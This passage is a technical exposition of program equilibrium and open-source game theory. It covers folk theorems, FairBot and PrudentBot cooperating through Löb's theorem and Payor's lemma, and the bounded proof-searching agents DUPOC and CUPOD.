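The two theorems differ in whether the program or the player randomises. Tennenholtz has each player choose a definite program, which may then randomise as it runs. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, a device always returns the same action against a given opposing device, but players may randomise earlier, when choosing which device to submit. Tennenholtz leaves random choices among programs for later study, which is why his theorem covers fewer payoffs even though his programs are more flexible.

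Randomising early also has a disadvantage if the most effective punishment is unpredictable, because an opponent that reads the device could learn which punishment was chosen. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by excluding devices that respond to the other side's fallback action. Programs that can read all of each other's code could respond to that action, and they could also read the other player's lottery number and choose their own to suit. For a similar lottery, in which each player secretly picks one of two numbers, Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic solution. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The number of primes represents the player's pick, which others cannot practically work out until the player reveals the factors.

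Players in this model may also choose an action privately, without committing, and the other player's device then cannot respond to it. Tennenholtz's players can't do this, because the other programs always read what they submit.

Both theorems assume that the players know the whole game, including each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for players with private information, using devices that can reveal it conditionally. Kalai and colleagues had already shown that devices can convey information even without revealing it directly. In their example, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability. Two players live at different places among the three, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own. To dig it up, both must go to the right place, but they cannot talk. Without devices, they can succeed at most two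 times in three. With devices, a player who has the treasure at home chooses a "stubborn" device, which keeps the player there, and otherwise chooses a "flexible" one. A flexible device sends the player to the opponent's home if the opponent's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. The players then always find the treasure.

### Too many equilibria

Neither theorem predicts which equilibrium will occur. All four agreements in the table above are equilibria, and mutual defection doesn't need a special program, because two DefectBots are in equilibrium.

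Code reading doesn't help the designers choose among these equilibria, since they submit their programs before any program reads anything. Suppose A submits the program for the lopsided agreement and B submits the one for full cooperation. Each program finds that the other's text isn't the one it requires and punishes, so both players get 0, although either agreement would have been better for both. Even if both players want full cooperation, they have to choose the same text. Adding a comment to CliqueBot's source code makes a different version, and each version cooperates only with its own copy.

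Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They write that such a match is hard to imagine without some communication, but quite likely if the parties can talk first, even if what they say isn't binding. This is a reasonable answer for many real transactions, but then the outcome is selected by the conversation, which the theorem doesn't describe.

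Whether CliqueBot does better than DefectBot depends on which other programs are available. Among the three programs in the table, CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot and sometimes does better, and Nakayama finds that it is the only one of the three that is evolutionarily stable. But against a program that cooperates only when it reads DefectBot's exact text, DefectBot gets 3 and CliqueBot gets 0.

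Another approach is to limit the available devices so that only good equilibria remain. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that allow only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, where no player can do better without another doing worse. But an efficient outcome can still be unfair. The lopsided agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto efficient because any change that gives B more would give A less.

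### Can designers be in equilibrium?

To check the condition for program equilibrium, a designer has to compare the payoff from one program with the payoffs from the alternatives, and each payoff depends on what happens in a single match. Critch and colleagues argue that researchers should understand single matches before assuming that designers are in equilibrium. They showed audiences of computer scientists a short program that searches for proofs, and most people guessed wrong about what it would do against a copy of itself. Designers who make such mistakes can't reliably compare the alternatives, though they might still happen to submit programs that are in equilibrium.

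A defender of equilibrium analysis can answer that designers do not always need to predict every match. With CliqueBot, a designer can assess every alternative at once, since any other program text makes the opponent defect and so gives a payoff of at most 0. The same reasoning works for every program in Tennenholtz's construction. Designers may also reach an equilibrium without calculating it. If they can see the results and replace their programs, a pair that is not in equilibrium will last only until one of them finds a profitable change. For example, two CooperateBots are unlikely to last long once one designer has tried DefectBot.

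This answer works well for CliqueBot only because CliqueBot treats every unfamiliar text the same way, which is also why adding a comment is enough to ruin cooperation. A program that examines what its opponent will do is less fragile but harder to predict, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting it. Designers may still reach an equilibrium by trial and error, but that takes time and repeated attempts, and a first mistake could do serious harm. So Critch and colleagues seem right that single matches should come first for programs that reason about each other.

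### What makes a Nash equilibrium believable

Critch and colleagues also argue that an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game already assumes a good deal of transparency. Their argument is easiest to see in a game with two equilibria, such as one that Kalai and colleagues use for a dispute over something indivisible:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

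Suppose a mediator proposes that A insist and B yield. Neither gains by departing from the proposal if the other follows it, but that doesn't explain why either should expect the other to follow it. B does better by yielding only if B thinks A will insist with probability above 0.6, and A does better by insisting only if A thinks B will yield with probability above 0.4. If A suspects that B has doubts, A may change plans, which gives B more reason to doubt, and so on. Critch and colleagues see no guarantee that this process converges, or that it converges to the mediator's proposal.

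If the players reach an equilibrium, each understands fairly accurately what the other will do. Critch and colleagues ask why the players shouldn't instead use whatever gave them this understanding to reveal commitments. An institution could change its internal rules and show the new ones to the other side, and software could do the same with its code. In the dispute above, the players could then commit to a fair lottery and average 2.5 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they could get 2 each instead of 0.

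There are good replies to this argument too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is believable even if the players don't understand each other, because defecting dominates. The argument is stronger for games like the dispute, where the best action depends on what one expects. Even there, predicting an action requires less knowledge than verifying a commitment. A driver can be confident that oncoming cars will follow the custom of keeping to their side of the road, without knowing anything about the other drivers' reasoning. To rely on a commitment, a player also has to know that the other side will follow the rules it has shown and can't change them afterwards. Critch and colleagues claim only that the conditions for a Nash equilibrium "often" allow commitments as well, which seems plausible for institutions and software that can change themselves.

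The folk theorems show that revealing programs usually adds many equilibria, so it would not determine which one the players reach. It could still make coordination easier if the programs cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves. Two designers who each submit a program like FairBot don't need to write identical code, as long as each program can prove that the other will cooperate.

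## Cooperation by proof with unlimited reasoning

FairBot cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, the outcome is hard to guess because each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. The paper came out of an April 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself.

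### Proofs about programs

Barasz and colleagues mostly use Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its statements are about whole numbers, but numbers can encode text, as they do in any computer. A program's source code can therefore be represented as a number, and running the program as a calculation. "This program returns C when it reads that one" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

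A proof is also a text, so it has a number too. For any statement φ, logicians write □φ for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Levine distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, which is our claim, made from outside PA, that such a proof exists. Because □φ is itself an arithmetical statement, it can appear as a line in a PA proof.

Löb's theorem relies on three facts about □, which hold for all statements φ and ψ:

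- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce it.
- Distributivity: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- Internal necessitation: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ has a proof, then it is also provable that φ has one, and PA proves this.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem answers a question that the logician Leon Henkin raised. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, covers much more than H:

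if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

H meets the condition, so PA proves it. An essay in Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If everything PA proves is true, then □φ → φ is true for every φ, but PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

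To prove Löb's theorem, suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. A program can refer to its own text by quining, and arithmetic has a similar tool, the diagonal lemma. It gives a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of PA:

1. □φ → φ, by assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distributivity from line 3.
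5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distributivity again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. ψ, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2.
10. □ψ, by necessitation from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Up to line 7, the argument only shows that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The assumption that provability of φ implies φ then gives line 8. Line 8 is equivalent to ψ, so PA has proved ψ, and φ follows.

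### FairBot against FairBot

In the notation used for CliqueBot, FairBot is

```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C when it reads FairBot.source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The search for a proof may never end, so a computer could not finish running FairBot in every match. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, and count it as cooperating with an opponent if the formula is true of that opponent's code. They call this substitution a "bait-and-switch", and justify it on the grounds that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives one such version.

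Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can verify from the code that if φ has a proof, then FairBot finds it and cooperates, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, and each player gets 2.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Mutual defection might also seem consistent, since both programs would defect if neither found a proof. If a program instead defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects, the same argument shows that two copies defect. Löb's theorem therefore favours whichever action the programs take when they find a proof, rather than cooperation as such. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, similarly warns that someone who brings about a terrible outcome because they believed it was probable is only helping a prophecy of doom to fulfil itself.

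The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Each line is again a theorem of PA:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
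5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Adding a comment to one bot's code ruins cooperation between CliqueBots but not between FairBots. Two FairBots can cooperate even when they search for proofs in different formal systems, if some common system supports the Löbian argument, both of their systems prove everything it proves, and the common system can prove this about them.

### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

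FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, so whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too. FairBot therefore never gets −1. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, because a player could get more than 2 only by defecting against a cooperating FairBot, which no program can do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this equilibrium in an appendix.

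FairBot's safety depends on the assumption that its formal system is sound. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The opponent will defect, but the unsound system proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets −1. The same FairBot still achieves mutual cooperation with FairBots that use sound systems, so doing well in those matches is no evidence that its reasoning is sound.

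### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the view that this is a virtue, using a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the person should go out and infect friends to repay it.

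The example is persuasive because the person does not care about the virus. As Barasz and colleagues point out, someone who cared about the virus as much as about their friends would have different payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. There is also a strategic reason to defect. Against FairBot, CooperateBot earns 2, the most any program can earn, so the other player has no reason to submit anything more careful.

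PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The DefectBot condition rules out CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. The condition uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that opponents like FairBot meet it. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists therefore requires the consistency of PA, which PA+1 assumes but PA cannot prove.

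| Opponent | PrudentBot's action | Opponent's action | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 0 | 0 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. If it used a system much stronger than PA+1 for the DefectBot condition, it would cooperate with more opponents without becoming less safe.

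PrudentBot's rule has to depend on how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose PA proves that some program X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. If X's rule depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards X, then X cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

### Computing a match in finite time

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's rule is a logical formula about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every mention of the opponent's action has to stand inside a □. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and FB, PB and DB for the three bots, the rules are

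FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

Here ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, so the last part of PrudentBot's rule is the PA+1 condition written in terms of PA. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently even if PA proves that they behave identically.

A Kripke model offers a short way to work out what modal agents do without searching for proofs. For this purpose, the model is a row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement is true or false at each level, and □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥. This level represents an imaginary case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The actual outcome of a match is the one that holds at all sufficiently high levels.

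At any given level, FairBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower level. PrudentBot requires this too, and it also requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot at every lower level except level 0, which the extra axiom of PA+1 excludes. The match between PrudentBot and FairBot then goes as follows:

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot |
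|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |

At level 0, everyone except DefectBot cooperates, because there are no lower levels where a condition could fail. At level 1, FairBot defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot defected at level 0. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other again, because they did so at level 0 and PrudentBot ignores FairBot's level-0 cooperation with DefectBot. At level 2, PrudentBot and FairBot still cooperate with each other, since FairBot defected against DefectBot at level 1, as PrudentBot requires.

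The calculation can stop once no boxed statement changes from one level to the next, because none will ever change again. Each boxed statement starts out true and can change only once, to false, since a failure at a lower level is also below every later level. A modal agent's rule contains finitely many boxes, so the changes must stop after finitely many levels. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program to check its results.

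If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would have to take into account FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0. It would therefore defect against FairBot from level 1 on, and FairBot would defect in return from level 2 on. PrudentBot would also fail to cooperate with itself.

Putting every mention of the opponent inside a □ also avoids the contradiction that arises when A copies B and B does the opposite of A. Suppose instead that A cooperates exactly when PA proves that B cooperates, and B cooperates exactly when PA proves that A defects. Both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, A cooperates and B defects, and from level 2 on both defect. This is consistent with B's rule because PA cannot prove that A defects. Working through the levels in this way gives exactly one outcome for any two modal agents.

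### No program does best against everyone

No program does best against every opponent, although PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every row of the results table. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, but another program can defect and get 3.

That opponent depends on X's text, so it isn't a modal agent, but modal agents can be just as spiteful. TrollBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 0. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

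Barasz and colleagues have some sympathy with the view that nobody is likely to meet TrollBot. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one might expect to encounter, but they don't know how to make the idea precise. Their WaitFairBot, which is slow to cooperate, is harder to dismiss as unnatural. It defects up to some level K, and after that it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K on. Up to level K it behaves exactly like DefectBot, so an agent that defects against DefectBot will be defecting by level K if K is large enough, and WaitFairBot then defects forever. Any modal agent that protects itself from DefectBot therefore misses out on cooperation with some opponents that would have cooperated after a delay.

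Considering only modal opponents can also hide weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot acts like FairBot against modal agents. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text exploits JustBot, getting 3 while JustBot gets −1.

Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker definition of optimality would work and what happens in other games. Programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not provide a way to solve it.

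### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem takes eleven lines and a strange sentence ψ. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch presents a shorter route, which uses a lemma by James Payor:

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof has six lines, each a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distributivity from line 1.
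3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This proof doesn't need internal necessitation or the sentence ψ. The self-reference is in x itself, whose condition mentions x.

Critch uses the lemma to prove that groups can cooperate. Let E be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove that E follows from every member being able to prove E. By the lemma, E is true. The members would also all cooperate if each looked for a proof that the others cooperate, as FairBot does. But the proof would be longer, because each member would have to reason about the others' reasoning about the rest. Critch estimates that his proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

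No member using PA can prove that no proof of E exists, because proving that anything is unprovable in PA would also prove that PA is consistent. This answers one reader's worry that a member would recklessly cooperate if it could prove that E is unprovable, since "if E is provable, then E" would then hold trivially.

With unlimited reasoning, Payor's lemma does not produce any new cooperation. Löb's theorem, formalized in PA, implies that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent. In the two-player case, a program can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if its own cooperation is provable. A comment under the post shows that this program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's rule. The lemma offers a simpler argument, which may also apply more widely. The LessWrong entry on *Payor's Lemma* mentions a possible version for probabilities, where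 Löb's theorem fails.

Some people prefer Payor's approach for a more philosophical reason. In the same discussion, one commenter objects that the Löbian argument is a poor model of good reasoning about how one's choice affects an opponent. The commenter wants the agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. It is unclear how far Payor's lemma meets this objection, because "if my cooperation is provable" is only a stand-in for "if I choose to cooperate", and the conditional holds trivially when the agent's cooperation is impossible.

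### A proof that refers to itself

Critch had earlier tried to make Löb's theorem more intuitive. In *Open technical problem*, he asks for a proof that refers to itself as a whole, instead of the usual proof about the self-referring sentence ψ. He argues that people often write documents that mention themselves ("the aim of this post is…") but seldom write single sentences that do, so such a proof might be easier to understand. He thought he could find one in about three months.

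The replies to Critch's post contain no accepted solution. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein had already published a computer-checked proof that uses quining, but Critch answered that it still relies on ψ. Anyone who has already proved Löb's theorem can use it to construct the kind of self-referring proof he wants, but that would be circular as an explanation, because the reader would have to understand the usual proof first. Another reply argued that ψ is the logical counterpart of a standard device for self-reference in programming, so avoiding it would require a new device in programming too. *Löb's Lemma* presents a less ambitious proof, in which the reader may assume a statement, derive a consequence, and then drop the assumption. This removes some nested brackets but isn't the self-referring proof that Critch asked for.

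### Berns's formalisation

In 2026, A. M. Berns translated the theory of modal agents into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work, called ModalAgents, is part of a public library named *Formalized agent foundations*. The 2014 paper's program calculated the outcomes of matches, but a mistake in the theory behind the calculation could have gone unnoticed. A Lean proof makes such a mistake much less likely, although people still have to check that the definitions match what they intended.

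According to Duclaux and colleagues, ModalAgents is the closest earlier work to their own Lean formalisation. It keeps the original paper's unlimited provability, so it has no measure of proof length, and it has no procedure for running the agents as programs. A designer therefore cannot use it to work out how long two real programs would have to search to find the proofs they need to cooperate.

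## Cooperation by proof with limited reasoning

DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that a real computer could run, because it considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch and colleagues study it together with its mirror image, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

```
def DUPOC_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "the opponent returns C when it reads DUPOC_k.source"):
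        return C
    else:
        return D

def CUPOD_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "the opponent returns D when it reads CUPOD_k.source"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The function `proof_search` goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof of the statement. There are only finitely many such strings, so both programs always halt.

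The value of k can change the result of a match. DefectBot defects against everyone, but a proof of this takes more than 10 characters. CUPOD(10) therefore finds no proof, cooperates and gets −1. CUPOD(10⁹) can consider proofs of up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. This is more than enough for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD(10⁹) finds one and defects.

If the proof system is sound, DUPOC(k) never cooperates with an opponent that defects, for the same reason as FairBot, so no opponent can exploit it. Soundness also means that CUPOD(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates, so it never exploits anyone.

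### Each program against its own copy

Before continuing, readers may want to guess what two copies of DUPOC(k) do when k is very large, and what two copies of CUPOD(k) do.

Critch and colleagues put the question about DUPOC to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and DUPOC would defect. Most had an infinite regress in mind. Proving that the copy cooperates would require proving that the copy finds a proof that the other copy finds a proof, and so on, and no such proof would fit into k characters. The same reasoning suggests that CUPOD finds no proof of defection and cooperates.

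For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, so both guesses are wrong. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists did not answer the DUPOC question correctly at first. A few did say that the programs would cooperate, but only because cooperating would be better for both, which doesn't help either program find a proof.

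### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of the length of proofs. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let n = f(k) for some computable function f. Critch's theorem is:

if the system proves that □ₙp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

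The theorem requires that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k), where E(n) is an upper limit on the number of characters the system needs to verify an n-character proof inside another proof. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems. In that case f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of log k, so f(k) = k and f(k) = k/2 both qualify. The logarithm appears because writing k down takes about log₂ k binary digits, and any proof about a particular k must contain it at least once.

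The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem. Take f(k) = k, assume that E(n) is proportional to n, and let m be about √k. For each k there is a sentence ψ(k) that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most m characters, then p(k)". The system proves each of these lines for all large k:

1. □ₖp(k) → p(k), by assumption.
2. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)), by a version of the diagonal lemma that allows for k.
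3. □ₘψ(k) → □ₖp(k). Given a proof of ψ(k) with at most m characters, one can add a verification of that same proof and conclude p(k). The total is well under k characters, because m is only √k.
4. □ₘψ(k) → p(k), from lines 3 and 1.
5. ψ(k), from lines 4 and 2.
6. □ₘψ(k), because the argument so far is one proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, which is fewer than √k.
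7. p(k), from lines 6 and 4.

Because ψ(k) refers to itself, the proof avoids the regress and doesn't need a separate layer for each program's reasoning about the other. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its size.

### Why the nicer program does worse

Let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This implication is provable from the code for every k, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. For large k, the resulting proof of p(k) also fits within the limit, since its length grows only like log k. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate, and each gets 2.

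Now let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". If p(k) has a short enough proof, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects. The rest of the argument is the same, and each copy gets 0.

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks nicer because it cooperates by default. The default matters only when the proof search fails, and against a copy the search succeeds. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work, and the prediction that two CUPODs will defect comes true in much the same way.

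Critch and colleagues draw a warning from this for organisations that are about to show each other their inner workings. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of a betrayal. If both would defect once they could confidently predict defection, greater openness could cause the defection they feared. The researchers suggest that organisations adopt rules more like DUPOC's before opening up. This is sensible advice if organisations reason somewhat like these programs, but the theorem gives no evidence that they do.

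*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* argues that the benefit of cooperating comes when the opponent reads a program's source code, before either program prints its answer. A program that prints D would not have won DUPOC's cooperation, so neither DUPOC nor its copy could gain by printing D. This holds even if the two run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, when neither answer can affect the other.

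### Programs that randomise

Critch and colleagues use a probabilistic DUPOC to answer the common question of whether these results depend on the rigidity of logic. This version has a second parameter, q, and searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects.

The bounded theorem applies in the same way to the statement that the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q. For large k, each copy therefore defects with probability at most 1 − q. The probability that at least one of them defects is at most 2(1 − q), so both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.9. If the two programs' random choices are independent, the bound rises to q², or 0.9025.

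This program can get a low payoff, since an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.95 sometimes defects. But cooperating lowers its payoff by only 1, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 3, so whenever its search succeeds, its payoff still averages at least 3q − q = 2q.

Critch and colleagues also think that the agents need not reason by formal proof, but that they must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive new beliefs from old ones, and represent their own derivations and the resources these take. They think any very general reasoner would have these abilities, because a reasoner without them would become more powerful by acquiring them. This argument gives a reason to expect similar behaviour from other kinds of agent, but does not prove that they would behave this way.

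### Cooperation that is easy to verify

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. If an opponent cooperates but its code is so convoluted that the shortest proof of this exceeds k characters, DUPOC defects and the opponent gets −1. If the opponent's designer rewrites the code more clearly without changing what it does, the payoff may rise to 2. DUPOC therefore gives designers a reason to make their programs' cooperation easy for others to verify, or "legible", as Critch and colleagues call it.

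It also gives them a reason to reward legibility in others. Roughly, if a program cooperates with everyone whose cooperation is easy to verify, DUPOC cooperates with it. Critch's 2016 theorem on robust cooperation makes this precise. An agent with limit k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both of their limits pass some threshold, even if their code and limits differ.

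The extra allowance G(ℓ) is needed because the opponent's limit may be enormously larger than the agent's own, and a proof about the opponent has to include that limit. When the computation needed to verify a proof is proportional to the proof's length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An agent facing a program of 1,000 characters would then search proofs up to 7 million characters longer than it otherwise would.

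This side of DUPOC is attractive if one wants AI systems that others can understand. But DUPOC takes advantage of CUPOD and other honest cooperators whose code it cannot analyse within its limit.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A symmetry argument supports this conjecture but is incomplete. The two programs are the same except that C and D are swapped, so they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. However, the swap does not extend to the proof checker. If the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof about C might be shorter than the matching proof about D, and a search with a fixed limit might find one and miss the other.

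Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. They start with Peano Arithmetic and add two symbols, one for each action. They also add an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, so exchanging the two action symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange would leave a program's ordinary code number unchanged, so they give each program a name that contains the action symbols. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

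Suppose DUPOC(k) plays a against CUPOD(k), which plays b. Swapping C and D everywhere, including in the statements the programs try to prove, flips both actions, because each proof search succeeds or fails as before. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the new match is the original one with the players' positions reversed. CUPOD plays the opposite of a in the new match and b in the original, so b is the opposite of a. The outcome is therefore (C, D) or (D, C), and DUPOC's unexploitability rules out (C, D), leaving (D, C).

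DUPOC therefore gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1 for every value of k. The proof applies to the system that Duclaux and colleagues chose; Critch and colleagues did not specify one. The result would need a different argument in a system that treats the two actions differently.

### Why it is hard to prove that a search fails

Both searches fail in this match. CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), but no proof of this has k characters or fewer. CUPOD(k) cooperates only because its own search finds no proof, and proofs that a search fails can be long.

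Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that certifying a failed proof search can take a longer proof than any the search considered. AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If a proof of at most k characters could always show what a program does after such a search fails, there would be one showing that AntiBot defects, and the search would have found it.

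How much longer is an open question, and the outcomes of some matches depend on it. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k). No such proof exists against DUPOC(k), so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC(k) needs a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, finds nothing. Both programs cooperate if this proof exists; otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 3.

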